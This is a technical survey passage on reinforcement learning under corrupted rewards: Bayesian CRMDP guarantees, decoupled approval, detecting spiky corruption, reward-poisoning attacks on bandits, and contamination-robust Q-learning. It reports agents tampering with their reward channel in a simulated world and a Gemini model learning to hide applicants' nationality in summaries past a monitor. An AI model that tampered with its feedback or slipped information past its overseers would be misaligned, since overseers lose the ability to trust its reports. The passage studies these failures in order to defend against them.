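To guarantee an answer even when observations disagree, the agent needs either a safe place to observe from or more places. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if it can get from any state to any other, the limit on corruption holds, and every state $s'$ meets at least one of these conditions:

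- the agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from a safe state,
- the agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from more than $2q$ states.

An observation from a safe state is correct by assumption. At most $q$ observations are wrong, so if the robot observes a reward from more than $2q$ states, more than $q$ observations are correct. The correct observations all agree, so the majority value is the true reward. Suppose $q = 2$ and the robot observes the shower's reward from five rooms, getting 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. A true reward of 1 would require three corrupt rooms, so the true reward is 0. With only four rooms, the observations could split two against two, and the robot could not tell which value was correct.

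Everitt and colleagues note that slightly weaker conditions are enough if the agent identifies corrupt states as it goes and then ignores them. Suppose at most one room is corrupt, and the robot can observe the shower's reward from the kitchen, the hall and the study, but the garden's reward only from the kitchen and the hall. If the shower's reward looks the same from the hall and the study but different from the kitchen, the robot knows the kitchen is corrupt. It can then trust what it observes from the hall about the garden, even though two rooms are too few for a majority to settle a disagreement.

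The proof also bounds the learning time of an agent that explores by choosing actions at random. The diameter $D$ of the class is the longest expected time the agent can need to get from one state to another by the quickest route.

1. By the quickest route, the agent reaches any given state $s$ within $2D$ steps with a probability of at least 1/2.
2. An agent acting at random happens to follow that route for $2D$ steps with probability $1/|\mathcal A|^{2D}$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. Its expected wait before it reaches $s$ is therefore at most $4D|\mathcal A|^{2D}$.
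3. Each visit to $s$ produces an observation about a particular state $s'$ with probability $1/|\mathcal S|$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. This multiplies the expected wait by $|\mathcal S|$.
4. There are $|\mathcal S|^2$ pairs of a state to observe from and a state to observe. Adding up the waits for all of them gives

$$\mathbb E[\text{learning time}] \;\le\; 4D\,|\mathcal A|^{2D}\,|\mathcal S|^3.$$

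This bound is very loose. In a house with ten rooms and ten actions, each leading to a different room, $D = 1$ and the bound is $4 \times 10^2 \times 10^3 = 400{,}000$ steps. But the robot sees one of 100 equally likely pairs at every step, so on average it will have seen them all after $100\,(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{100}) \approx 519$ steps. The bound is too high partly because step 4 adds up the waits as if the robot could collect only one pair at a time. Step 2 loosens the bound more in larger environments. With $D = 5$ and the same numbers of rooms and actions, the bound is $2 \times 10^{14}$ steps. The theorem only requires a finite number, and a robot that planned its route would need far fewer steps.

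### Why the prior washes out

Under the same conditions, Everitt and colleagues prove that the CR agent has sublinear regret:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\,\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi^{\mathrm{CR}},t)=0.$$

The proof compares the CR agent with a policy that nobody would call Bayesian. This policy explores at random until it has learned the true reward function. It then switches to UCRL2, an existing algorithm for environments in which the agent still has to learn the transition probabilities. In every environment in the class, its regret is at most

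$$N + c\,D\,|\mathcal S|\sqrt{t\,|\mathcal A|\log t} + \sqrt t,$$

where $N$ is the bound on the learning time and $c$ is a constant. The middle term is UCRL2's regret when it works as intended. The last term covers the chance of $1/\sqrt t$ that it doesn't, in which case it could lose up to 1 at each of $t$ steps. All three terms grow more slowly than $t$.

The comparison policy therefore has sublinear prior-averaged regret under any prior. No policy has lower prior-averaged regret than the CR agent, so the CR agent's is also sublinear. As before, the CR agent's regret in an environment is at most this average divided by the environment's prior probability, so its regret is sublinear in every environment.

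The prior needs only full support. It need not be uniform, and it can favour accurate sensors or broken ones. The strict-preference condition no longer matters. But if the class is infinite, some environments have arbitrarily small prior probabilities, so this argument bounds the regret in each environment but doesn't give a single bound for all of them.

A numerical example shows how long a bad prior can last. After the robot reads 1 in the shower, suppose it gives a short circuit a probability of only one in a million. The kitchen is worth 0.8, and the person there will tell the robot the truth about the shower. Going to ask takes one step away from the shower, which costs 0.2 if the shower is good. Staying costs 0.8 per step if it isn't. Writing $p$ for the probability of a short circuit and $t$ for the number of steps left, the expected losses are

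$$\text{stay: } 0.8\,p\,t, \qquad \text{ask: } 0.2\,(1-p).$$

For $p$ equal to one in a million, asking is better once $t$ exceeds about 250,000. With less time than that, the CR agent stays in the shower and can lose up to about 200,000 in total. With more time, it asks straight away and then goes to the better room. Its total loss therefore never exceeds that amount, and its average loss per step approaches zero as $t$ grows. If there were nobody to ask, the same agent would lose 0.8 at every step.

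If the robot gives the short circuit a probability of exactly zero, asking has no expected benefit however long the robot will run. It stays in the shower and loses 0.8 per step, so its regret again grows linearly. If it overhears the person say that the shower is worthless, its posterior may be undefined, because every environment it considers possible gives that remark probability zero and Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero. But if its class includes a house where the kitchen is corrupt, the robot concludes that it misheard because of that corruption and goes back to the shower.

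Designers can exclude the true environment by accident if they set $q$ too low. For example, if three states are corrupt and $q = 2$, the true environment has prior probability zero. A larger $q$ avoids this, but each extra corrupt state it allows requires two more places to observe from.

### Evaluations, stories and human actions

Everitt and colleagues apply the theorem to three ways of teaching an agent what people want.

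In one version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a person occasionally gives the agent a careful evaluation of some situation. The person can do this while the agent is in the lab, even if the situation arises elsewhere, so every state can meet the safe-state condition.

An agent can also learn values from stories, such as novels, films and news reports, which show what people approve of. A story can describe almost any state, and the agent can hear stories in many states, so the condition of more than $2q$ states is realistic. The agent might still find a state in which it hears only stories that praise it. If there are few such states, the agent can reject those stories because they conflict with most of what it hears elsewhere.

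Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is less secure. When the person chooses one action over another, the agent learns about the states those actions lead to, which are usually only a few steps away. Each state may therefore have fewer than $2q$ places from which the agent can learn about it. The agent in the earlier example failed for this reason. It misperceived the person's actions in room 2, and nothing it saw in room 1 was evidence about the person's preference.

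In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can observe each state's reward from only one state, the state itself, and $1 > 2q$ only if $q = 0$. The conditions therefore hold only if every state is safe or no state is corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories and evaluations can solve the problem of sensory corruption under reasonably realistic assumptions, while ordinary rewards and observed actions probably can't. They expect agents that combine several sources to be safest, and compare them with people, who learn their values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgments.

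### When every source makes the same mistake

These conclusions cover only errors that depend on where the agent is. If the supervisor wrongly believes that showering is good for the robot, the robot will get the same wrong answer whether it asks in the kitchen, the hall or the lab, even though the lab's sensors work perfectly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational behaviour and mistaken evaluations probably call for different assumptions.

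A large number of observations can therefore make a conclusion seem more reliable than it is. If five sources are each independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. If all the sources repeat the opinion of one supervisor who is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, whether there are five sources or five hundred.

If the class allows every state to be corrupt, the impossibility theorem holds again. For any environment with true reward function $\dot R$, the class also contains one with true reward function $1 - \dot R$ and the same observations from every state. The agent therefore can't tell a house in which every source is right from one in which every source is wrong in a consistent way. The rest of the mirror-image proof applies unchanged.

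### Decoupled approval in trained agents

Decoupling can also help when every state is corrupt, if the corruption has a simple enough form. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train agents on a supervisor's approval of individual actions in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. The algorithm then uses the answer to adjust the policy.

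Suppose an agent can either work, which has an approval of 1, or tamper, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives. The agent picks each action half the time. An ordinary agent gets feedback on the action it has just taken, so working earns 1, tampering earns 10, and training reinforces tampering. With decoupled approval, the extra 10 is added to half of the feedback about working and half of the feedback about tampering. The average feedback is then 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so working keeps its advantage of 1.

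Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds for any corruption that adds the same amount to the feedback on every action the agent might ask about. Such corruption does not change the expected update in their version of policy gradients, a standard family of training algorithms. It can occur in any number of states, because a constant added to both sides of a comparison cancels.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. Its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the correct feedback by more than 10.

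| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained directly on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval itself. The approval agents choose each action for its immediate approval, so they have no reason to seek out the blocks, though they tamper when they come across them. Decoupling then removed more than half of the remaining tampering for Q-learning agents and two thirds for policy-gradient agents. The best decoupled agent tampered no more often than an agent with nothing to gain from tampering.

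The results average only two training runs, though tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs for all but the ordinary agents. The supervisor was a neural network that had learned from the true rewards, so the experiment didn't test what happens when approval is mistaken. The experiment supports decoupled feedback in general, but it doesn't test the theorem about the CR agent, because these agents don't keep a posterior over kinds of corruption.

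Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises the feedback only on questions about that action, for instance by persuading the supervisor that it was a good idea. In the example, suppose tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering. If the agent tampers half the time, the average feedback is 5 for tampering and 1 for working, so training reinforces tampering. If it tampers less than 10% of the time, the average for tampering is below 1, so training still favors working. This fits Uesato and colleagues' suggestion that the method may still work when such actions are available, as long as the agent rarely chooses them.

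### A second evaluator that isn't independent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, ran a related experiment with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first summarises a loan application, supposedly leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality in its summaries without alerting a monitor. The model didn't learn to do this when the researchers rewarded each step only with its own immediate score.

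Farquhar and colleagues then changed how they scored the summary. A separate, frozen model read it and made the loan decision, and the outcome became the score. They describe this scheme as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The model being trained again learned to smuggle in nationality, hinting at it through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to the hints. Because the frozen model's only information about the application was text written by the first model, it did not provide an independent observation.

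Farquhar and colleagues recommend basing approval on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, without waiting for its results. Their method doesn't sample a separate action for the overseer to evaluate, so the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of its current action. In a small grid world where an agent can block a camera, they added random errors to the approval and still found settings in which the agent did its task without tampering. David Lindner, who worked on the study, told podcast host Daniel Filan that random errors are a fairly benign case, that systematic bias could be more harmful, and that its effect is an open question.

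### Do language models use a verified result?

An agent also has to draw the right conclusion from the extra data. Nik Khah tested language models, without further training, on the game with two buttons and a scorekeeper. The models were given the one verified result that a Bayesian agent needs to tell whether the scorekeeper is lying. The larger of two Qwen2.5 models, with 72 billion parameters, identified every liar, but it also called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time when nothing in the game had changed. The model always got these cases right when the prompt stated the answer, so it could read the question. Its accuracy on honest scorekeepers also fell by about 35 percentage points when the verified result came from round 6 instead of round 5, which should make no difference.

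At these rates, an accusation from the model is weak evidence. If half of all scorekeepers lie, an accusation raises the probability of a lie from 50% to about 72%. If only 2% lie, it raises the probability to about 5%, so roughly 95% of the accusations are false.

The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, and Nik Khah notes that they might do better if they could reason first. They are also much older than the strongest models of 2026. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar bias, but its results on honest scorekeepers don't count under a strict reading of the rules Nik Khah set in advance.

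Nik Khah also asked the models which of two new buttons was the winning one, using only the same scorekeeper's reports. If the scorekeeper is lying, the right choice is the button it reports as losing. In games where the Qwen models had correctly identified a lying scorekeeper in a separate prompt, they still followed its reports more than 80% of the time.

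## When true reward is smooth and corruption is not

A robot often has only one reading of the reward in each place, from the sensor there, and nobody to ask whether it is right. One reading can still be evidence that another is wrong if the robot knows something about how true rewards are related. Suppose the robot cleans a corridor where neighbouring spots are worth about the same. A reading of 1 between readings of 0.3 and 0.5 then looks wrong, even though nobody has checked the sensor.

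Mancuso, Kisielewski, Lindner and Singh develop this idea in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*. They keep ordinary feedback and restrict the class of environments instead.

### What makes corruption spiky

The designers supply a distance $d(s, s')$ between any two states, on the same scale as the rewards. In a spiky CRMDP, true reward never changes by more than this distance:

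$$|\dot R(s) - \dot R(s')| \le d(s, s').$$

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. The observed rewards of corrupt states must also break the rule more than those of honest states, meaning states that aren't corrupt. To measure this, we can add up the amounts by which a state's reading breaks the rule:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} \max\big(0,\; |\hat R(s) - \hat R(s')| - d(s, s')\big).$$

Every corrupt state must have a larger total violation $V$ than every honest state. The formula needs a maximum so that pairs of states that satisfy the rule count as 0. With a minimum, violations would count as 0 and only pairs that satisfy the rule would contribute.

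Two honest states never clash, because their readings are their true rewards. An honest state can still have a positive total if it clashes with a corrupt one.

The rule puts no limit on how wrong a corrupt reading can be, so it allows the short-circuited shower. The assumption that readings are always within some small $\varepsilon$ of the truth ruled that case out. A large error helps here because it is easier to notice.

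### Finding the corrupt states

Once the agent has a reading from every state, the detection algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute each state's total violation and rank the states from highest to lowest.
2. If no two of the remaining states clash, stop.
3. Otherwise, remove the highest-ranked remaining state, mark it as corrupt, and go back to step 2.

A corridor has four positions, each 0.1 from the next. The robot's observed rewards at these positions are, in order, 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 0.5.

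| Position | Observed reward | Clashes with positions | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1, 2 and 4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.4 |

Position 3 has three violations and the others have one each. The algorithm removes position 3, finds no violations among the other three, and stops.

The remaining readings also limit what position 3 can be worth. For every honest state $s'$, the true reward of a removed state $s$ must satisfy

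$$\hat R(s') - d(s, s') \;\le\; \dot R(s) \;\le\; \hat R(s') + d(s, s').$$

The reading at position 2 is 0.3, so the true reward at position 3 is between 0.2 and 0.4. The reading at position 4 is 0.5, so the true reward at position 3 is also between 0.4 and 0.6. Only 0.4 is in both ranges, so the robot has learned the exact reward at position 3 even though the sensor there was useless. Usually, the bounds leave a range of possible values.

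The algorithm never removes an honest state from a spiky CRMDP. The corrupt states rank first, and once they are all removed, only honest states remain, so there are no clashes and the algorithm stops. To guarantee that it finds every corrupt state, we also need each one to clash with at least one honest state. If a corrupt state clashed only with other corrupt states, the algorithm could remove those, stop, and leave a false reading in place.

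### The environments this prior excludes

The CR agent failed with two corrupt states because its readings could not rule out a swapped environment, in which its preferred room was nearly worthless. The spiky assumption gives such environments a prior probability of zero.

Knowing that the true reward is smooth would not be enough to tell it from corrupt reward. Suppose the three rooms with readings of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 are in a row, with a distance of 1/3 between neighbours. If the readings of the two end rooms have been swapped, the true rewards are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, which are just as smooth as the readings. The true rewards in the mirror-image environments from the impossibility theorem are also equally smooth, since $1 - \dot R$ changes as much between two states as $\dot R$ does.

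The requirement that corrupt states stand out, meaning that each one clashes with an honest state, excludes these cases. In the row of three rooms no readings clash, so a robot that assumes this requirement concludes that all three sensors work. It goes to the room that reads 1, whatever weights its prior gives to the environments in the class. Mirroring turns every working sensor into an inverting one, so if all the sensors in a corridor work, its mirror image has no honest states. The requirement excludes that mirror image because its corrupt states have no honest state to clash with.

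The readings in the row of rooms support this conclusion only if we assume, as the designers did in advance, that no wiring fault has swapped the two end rooms. If that assumption is wrong, the robot loses 2/3 at every step and never finds out.

### From detection to a good policy

Mancuso and colleagues show that an agent can learn an optimal policy by combining the detection algorithm with any common reinforcement learning algorithm, provided that some optimal policy avoids all the corrupt states.

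This is a strong condition. In the corridor, position 4 is worth the most, and its sensor works. But a robot that starts at position 1 and can move only one position at a time has to pass through position 3 to get there. If it refused to enter corrupt states, it would stop at position 2 and lose 0.2 at every step. A robot that used the bounds would know position 3 is harmless and walk through it.

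The condition also fails when the best state is corrupt. Suppose the readings are 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 0.3. The algorithm again removes position 3, but that position's true reward could now be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. The best uncorrupted positions are worth 0.3. The robot could lose 0.1 per step either by staying in one of them or by moving to position 3, and it has to choose between these risks using its prior. Further readings can't change the relative odds of the values between 0.2 and 0.4.

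The possible loss is still small. Suppose the agent can move freely and stay in any state, and every corrupt state is within a distance $\delta$ of some honest state. The true reward of a corrupt state is then at most $\delta$ higher than that of the nearby honest state, so an agent that settles in the best honest state loses at most $\delta$ per step. In the corridor this bound is 0.1, whereas the CR agent could lose $1 - 1/n$ per step in the class with two corrupt states.

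Mancuso and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simple gridworlds, where an agent moves between the squares of a small board. The algorithm detected the corrupt states, and the agent still learned the optimal policy, so detection can work alongside ordinary training when the assumptions suit the environment. Finding a suitable distance for a real house is harder, and the gridworld experiments didn't test it.

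### Choosing the wrong distance

The designers put everything they know about how reward varies into the distance. If they set every distance to 1, the rule allows any rewards between 0 and 1, so no readings can conflict and the robot accepts whatever its sensors show.

Smaller errors matter too. Keep the corridor with readings of 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 0.5, and change the distance between neighbouring positions:

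- At 0.2, the algorithm still removes position 3, but its true reward could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5.
- At 0.5, only positions 2 and 3 clash. They have the same total violation, so the ranking can't show which of them is corrupt.
- At 0.7, nothing clashes, and the robot goes to position 3 for a reward of 1 that isn't there.
- At 0.05, every pair clashes. The algorithm removes positions 3, 1 and 2 in that order and keeps only position 4.

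In the last case the robot discards two uncorrupted readings, then concludes from position 4 that position 3 is worth between 0.45 and 0.55, although the true value is 0.4. Designers who are unsure should probably choose a larger distance and accept that the robot will miss some corruption, because a distance that is too small gives the true environment a prior probability of zero. The true environment remains possible if the distance is too large, though the robot may be unable to identify it.

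True reward may also change sharply between nearby states. A delivery robot might get a true reward of 1 at the right door and 0 at the next door. To allow for this, the distance between neighbouring doors would have to be 1, which would make the rule useless there. The designers could instead define distance by a feature other than position, such as whether the robot has the right parcel for that door, but then they would need to know which features affect the true reward.

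### Corruption that spreads

The algorithm also depends on corrupt states standing out from their surroundings. Suppose the corridor's true rewards are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 as before, but a fault affects positions 2, 3 and 4, which now read 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9. These three false readings are consistent with each other. Position 1's correct reading of 0.2 is inconsistent with all of them, giving it a total violation of 1.6, the same as the corrupt position in the first example. The algorithm removes position 1 and infers that its true reward is between 0.8 and 1.

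Such faults are plausible. In Everitt and colleagues' model of the boat race, corruption raises the observed reward on the whole loop that the boat follows, so many of the corrupt states are adjacent. They also model a hijacked reward channel as a set of states. If the observed reward is 1 everywhere in that set, it is perfectly smooth there. Whether the algorithm detects the corrupt states depends on how many uncorrupted states are close enough for their rewards to conflict with the corrupt ones.

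A fault can even begin without a sudden jump in the reading. For example, a heat-sensitive sensor's reading might rise by 0.05 with each step towards the stove while the true reward stays the same. If neighbouring steps are 0.1 apart, no two readings differ by more than the smoothness assumption allows, yet after ten steps the reading is 0.5 too high. The short-circuited shower fits the spiky assumption better, provided the designers can justify a small distance between the shower and some room where the reading is correct.

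### Corruption with a limited total

Another approach assumes that true reward is smooth and lets corruption occur anywhere, but limits its total amount over time. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (Kang, Hsieh and Lee, 2023) studies an agent that chooses from a continuous range of options whose true rewards obey a Lipschitz condition. An adversary can alter the rewards the agent sees, up to a total budget of $C$. The paper's algorithms achieve sublinear regret for suitably limited budgets without being given $C$, even if the adversary sees each choice before altering the reward.

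This doesn't help the robot in the shower. If the true reward there is 0 and the sensor always shows 1, staying for $t$ steps adds $t$ to the total corruption, so the budget would have to grow as fast as the robot's lifetime.

Smoothness may not contain the damage even when the corruption budget is limited. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) considers agents that see a description of each situation before they choose. If the reward function is not smooth enough for the number of dimensions in that description, corruption keeps affecting finer and finer decisions over time.

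Linear rewards give the agent a different kind of structure. Each option has a list of features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them, with the same unknown weights for every option. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives an example with three options, whose features are $(0, 1)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 2)$. The true weights are $(1, 1)$, so the expected rewards are 1, 3 and 1. An adversary wants the agent to choose option 1 in nearly every round, using total corruption that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

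Whatever the weights are, the features force the rewards to satisfy

$$r_2 + r_3 = 4 r_1.$$

The adversary can't keep changing the reward of option 1, because the agent is supposed to choose that option in almost every round and the total corruption is limited. The agent therefore learns that $r_1$ is about 1, so the other two rewards add up to about 4 and at least one of them is about 2 or more. No linear reward function that keeps $r_1$ at 1 makes option 1 look best. LinUCB, a standard algorithm with no special protection against corruption, resists this attack.

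Without option 3, the attack would work, because the adversary could make the rewards look as if the weights were $(-2, 1)$, which gives option 1 its true reward of 1 and option 2 a reward of 0. Wang and colleagues also prove that an adversary can always succeed when no such relation connects the options, with an average amount of corruption that shrinks toward zero.

An equation like this can also reveal permanent corruption, but may not locate it. Suppose the readings are fixed at 1, 3 and 4. Substituting them for the true rewards makes the left side 7 and the right side 4, so at least one reading is false. Changing any one of the three can restore the equation: $r_1$ to 1.75, $r_2$ to 0, or $r_3$ to 1. Option 3 is best after either of the first two changes, and option 2 is best after the last. The agent would need another equation, or a prior, to choose among these corrections.

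Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, extend the analysis to linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features and an action can affect later states. They ask whether an adversary could make a target policy look strictly best in every state it visits, without changing the rewards the agent gets while following it. If so, some attack succeeds even as the average amount of tampering shrinks toward zero. If not, the environment resists such attacks even when the agent uses a standard algorithm. The same environment may resist attacks that promote one target policy but be vulnerable to attacks that promote another.

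Most real environments aren't linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained a neural network to find approximately linear descriptions of three simulated control tasks. Their test predicted the results of most attacks on these descriptions, but they caution that its guarantee may not hold for the original tasks. The test could also give different answers for the same task depending on the training run. An answer of "robust" therefore applies to one description of the environment, and the designer still has to justify using that description.

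## When feedback is noisy and only sometimes wrong

A short-circuited sensor gives the same false reading on every visit, so a robot learns nothing by going back. But if a loose wire makes the sensor fail only on some visits, each reading is new evidence, and the robot might collect enough correct readings to outweigh the false ones. How well this works depends on whether the true rewards vary from visit to visit, and on whether the failures are spread evenly or concentrated in the same places.

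Statisticians study such failures with a contamination model that goes back to Peter Huber, a founder of robust statistics. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, apply it to rewards. At each step, with probability $1-\varepsilon$, the agent sees a draw from the true reward distribution of its current state and action. Otherwise it sees a number chosen by an adversary. This number can be arbitrarily large and can depend on the state, the action and the whole history. The only restriction is that $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2.

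### When the true reward is always the same

Suppose the shower is always worth 0, and a loose wire makes the sensor show 1 on 30% of visits. The average reading approaches 0.3, but the median is correct whenever most of the readings are. The chance that most readings are wrong is 16% with 5 readings, 2.6% with 21 and about 0.001% with 101.

Maity and Mitra point out that when the true rewards don't vary, an agent can use this method to recover them exactly. Repeated visits to one room serve the same purpose as observers in different rooms did under decoupled feedback.

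A Bayesian agent that knows the failure rate is below 1/2 will also learn the true reward, whatever weights its prior gives to the remaining possibilities. But if its class includes a shower worth 1 whose sensor shows 0 on 70% of visits, that shower produces the same 70% zeros and 30% ones as a shower worth 0 whose sensor shows 1 on 30% of visits, so the readings never change the agent's odds between the two. The median therefore works only because the designers have ruled out a sensor that is wrong more often than right.

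### Two gardens with the same readings

Now suppose the true reward varies. The robot weeds a garden, and each visit is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. The sensor fails on 10% of visits.

| | Success rate | Reading when the sensor fails | Share of readings that are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor garden | 4/9 | always 1 | $0.9 \times \tfrac49 + 0.1 = 0.5$ |
| Good garden | 5/9 | always 0 | $0.9 \times \tfrac59 = 0.5$ |

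The robot sees a sequence of fair coin flips in both gardens, so it can't learn which garden it is in, however many visits it makes. Any estimate of the success rate is off by at least 1/18 (about 0.056) in one of them.

The gap of 1/9 between the gardens is the largest that 10% contamination can hide when rewards are 0 or 1. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) gives the general rule that contamination at rate $\varepsilon$ can make two distributions indistinguishable if their total variation distance is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 1/9 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event.

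More data reduces the sampling error but not the error from contamination. After $n$ readings, the share of ones has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt n$. With 100 readings, this adds an error of about 0.056 to the robot's estimate of the success rate, which is also the most that contamination can add. With 10,000 readings, the sampling error falls to 0.0056, but contamination can still add 0.056.

The same pattern holds for other distributions. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) reports a bound for the median of $n$ readings from a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If less than a fifth of the readings are corrupt, the squared error is at most of the order

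$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1n + \varepsilon^2\right).$$

Only the first term vanishes as data accumulates. No other method improves on this error by more than a constant factor. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) gives a general form for the best achievable error, which is the larger of the error one would have without contamination and the greatest difference that contamination can conceal.

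### What the prior decides in the garden

If half of the readings are 1, the success rate must lie between 4/9 and 5/9. A Bayesian agent with a full-support prior will eventually learn this, even if it starts out nearly certain that the garden is hopeless. It can learn more about the success rate only through what its prior assumes about the failures.

Suppose the robot considers only the two gardens in the table, and a safe room is worth 0.5. If its prior odds are 3 to 1 for the poor garden, it expects 0.472 from weeding and goes to the safe room. If they are 3 to 1 for the good garden, it expects 0.528 and stays outside. Either way, it keeps its choice forever and loses 1/18 per step if the choice is wrong.

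Regret is again linear, but the loss per step is much smaller than the $1 - 1/n$ that was possible with two corrupt states. Here the prior controls a range of width 1/9, which better sensors would narrow to about 0.01 at a failure rate of 1%.

### Rare, large rewards

Contamination does more damage when rewards have no upper limit. Maity and Mitra prove this with two environments that have one state and one action each. In the first, the reward is usually 0 but occasionally large and positive, and in the second it is occasionally large and negative. The adversary then adds false readings that make the two look alike. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and rewards whose standard deviation is at most 1, the construction gives these probabilities:

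| Value | True reward, first environment | True reward, second environment | Corrupt reading, first environment | Corrupt reading, second environment | Observed in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 | 2.8% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| 0 | 97.2% | 97.2% | 25% | 25% | 90% |
| −3.16 | 0% | 2.8% | 50% | 25% | 5% |

The true mean rewards are 0.088 and −0.088, and the observed distributions are identical. In general the two means are

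$$\pm\frac{\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon}{4(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

Because of the square root, even a little contamination causes a surprisingly large unavoidable error. If the failure rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, this error falls from 0.056 to 0.0005 in the garden, but only from 0.088 to 0.008 in this construction, because the rare rewards grow to 31.6 as they become rarer.

This can't happen in a CRMDP because its rewards are bounded. If the rare reward $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ can be at most 1, then $\sigma$ is at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the means are only about $\varepsilon/4$ away from zero. The house robot's situation is therefore closer to the garden example.

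### A learner that nearly reaches the limit

Maity and Mitra also build a version of Q-learning that tolerates contamination. It estimates the value $Q^*$ of each action in each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts optimally. A reward that arrives $k$ steps later counts for $\gamma^k$ as much, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. At each step the algorithm does the following:

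1. It adds the new reading to a list for the current state and action.
2. It splits the list in half, uses one half to set an upper and a lower cut-off, and averages the readings in the other half that fall between them.
3. It replaces this average with 0 if it lies outside a plausible range, which narrows as readings accumulate.
4. It makes the usual Q-learning update, with the filtered average in place of the latest reading.

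Step 3 is there because the trimmed average is reliable only with high probability. Without this step, a single estimate that is far off could spoil everything the agent has learned.

After $T$ steps, leaving out constants, logarithms and a small term for the starting values, the error in the estimate of $Q^*$ is with high probability at most

$$\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\lambda_{\min}^{3/2}(1-\gamma)^{5/2}\sqrt T} \;+\; \frac{\tilde\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon}{\lambda_{\min}(1-\gamma)}.$$

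Here $\tilde\sigma$ bounds both the size of the mean rewards and their standard deviation, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the share of steps the agent spends on its least-visited state-action pair. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the false readings, so it is the same whether an adversary reports a reward of ten or a billion.

In a house with ten rooms and ten actions, where all room-action pairs are equally common, $\lambda_{\min} = 0.01$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound's two terms are equal after about a million steps, and further steps can at best halve the bound.

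The matching lower bound applies to every estimator, including Bayesian ones. In at least one environment, the estimator misses $Q^*$ by at least $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon/(8(1-\gamma))$ with probability at least 1/4, however many samples it gets. This bound depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ in the same way as the second term, but it lacks $\lambda_{\min}$, which is a factor of 100 in the ten-room house. That factor may come from the proof rather than the problem, because Maity and Mitra show that each reward estimate ends up within about $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the truth, however rare the visits, and if every reward is off by at most $e$, the optimal values are off by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$.

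The lower bound applies to estimates, and a wrong estimate need not lead to a wrong choice. The two environments in the proof have only one action, so the agent cannot lose reward by choosing badly. The garden example shows that it can lose reward once it has another place to go.

The algorithm requires $\varepsilon$ or an upper limit on it. A second version has nearly the same guarantee without requiring any information about the means and variances of the rewards. In simulations on small standard tasks, including a gridworld and a taxi game, ordinary Q-learning made large errors while the robust versions settled close to the correct values.

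### When the errors gather in one place

In the contamination model, a reading is equally likely to be false in every room. If errors are instead concentrated in one room, the overall error rate is a poor guide to what an agent can learn. Suppose a robot divides its time equally among twenty rooms, and only the shower sensor is broken, giving a false reading on every visit. Just 5% of all readings are false, far below the limit of 1/2, but the median reading in the shower will always be wrong.

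Human feedback can fail like this too, if people make the same mistake about the same kind of question. Suppose the robot asks people to compare two cleaning products, A and B. On 95% of surfaces the products are equally good and people answer at random. The other 5% are marble, where one product is better but looks worse at first, so people name the better one only 40% of the time.

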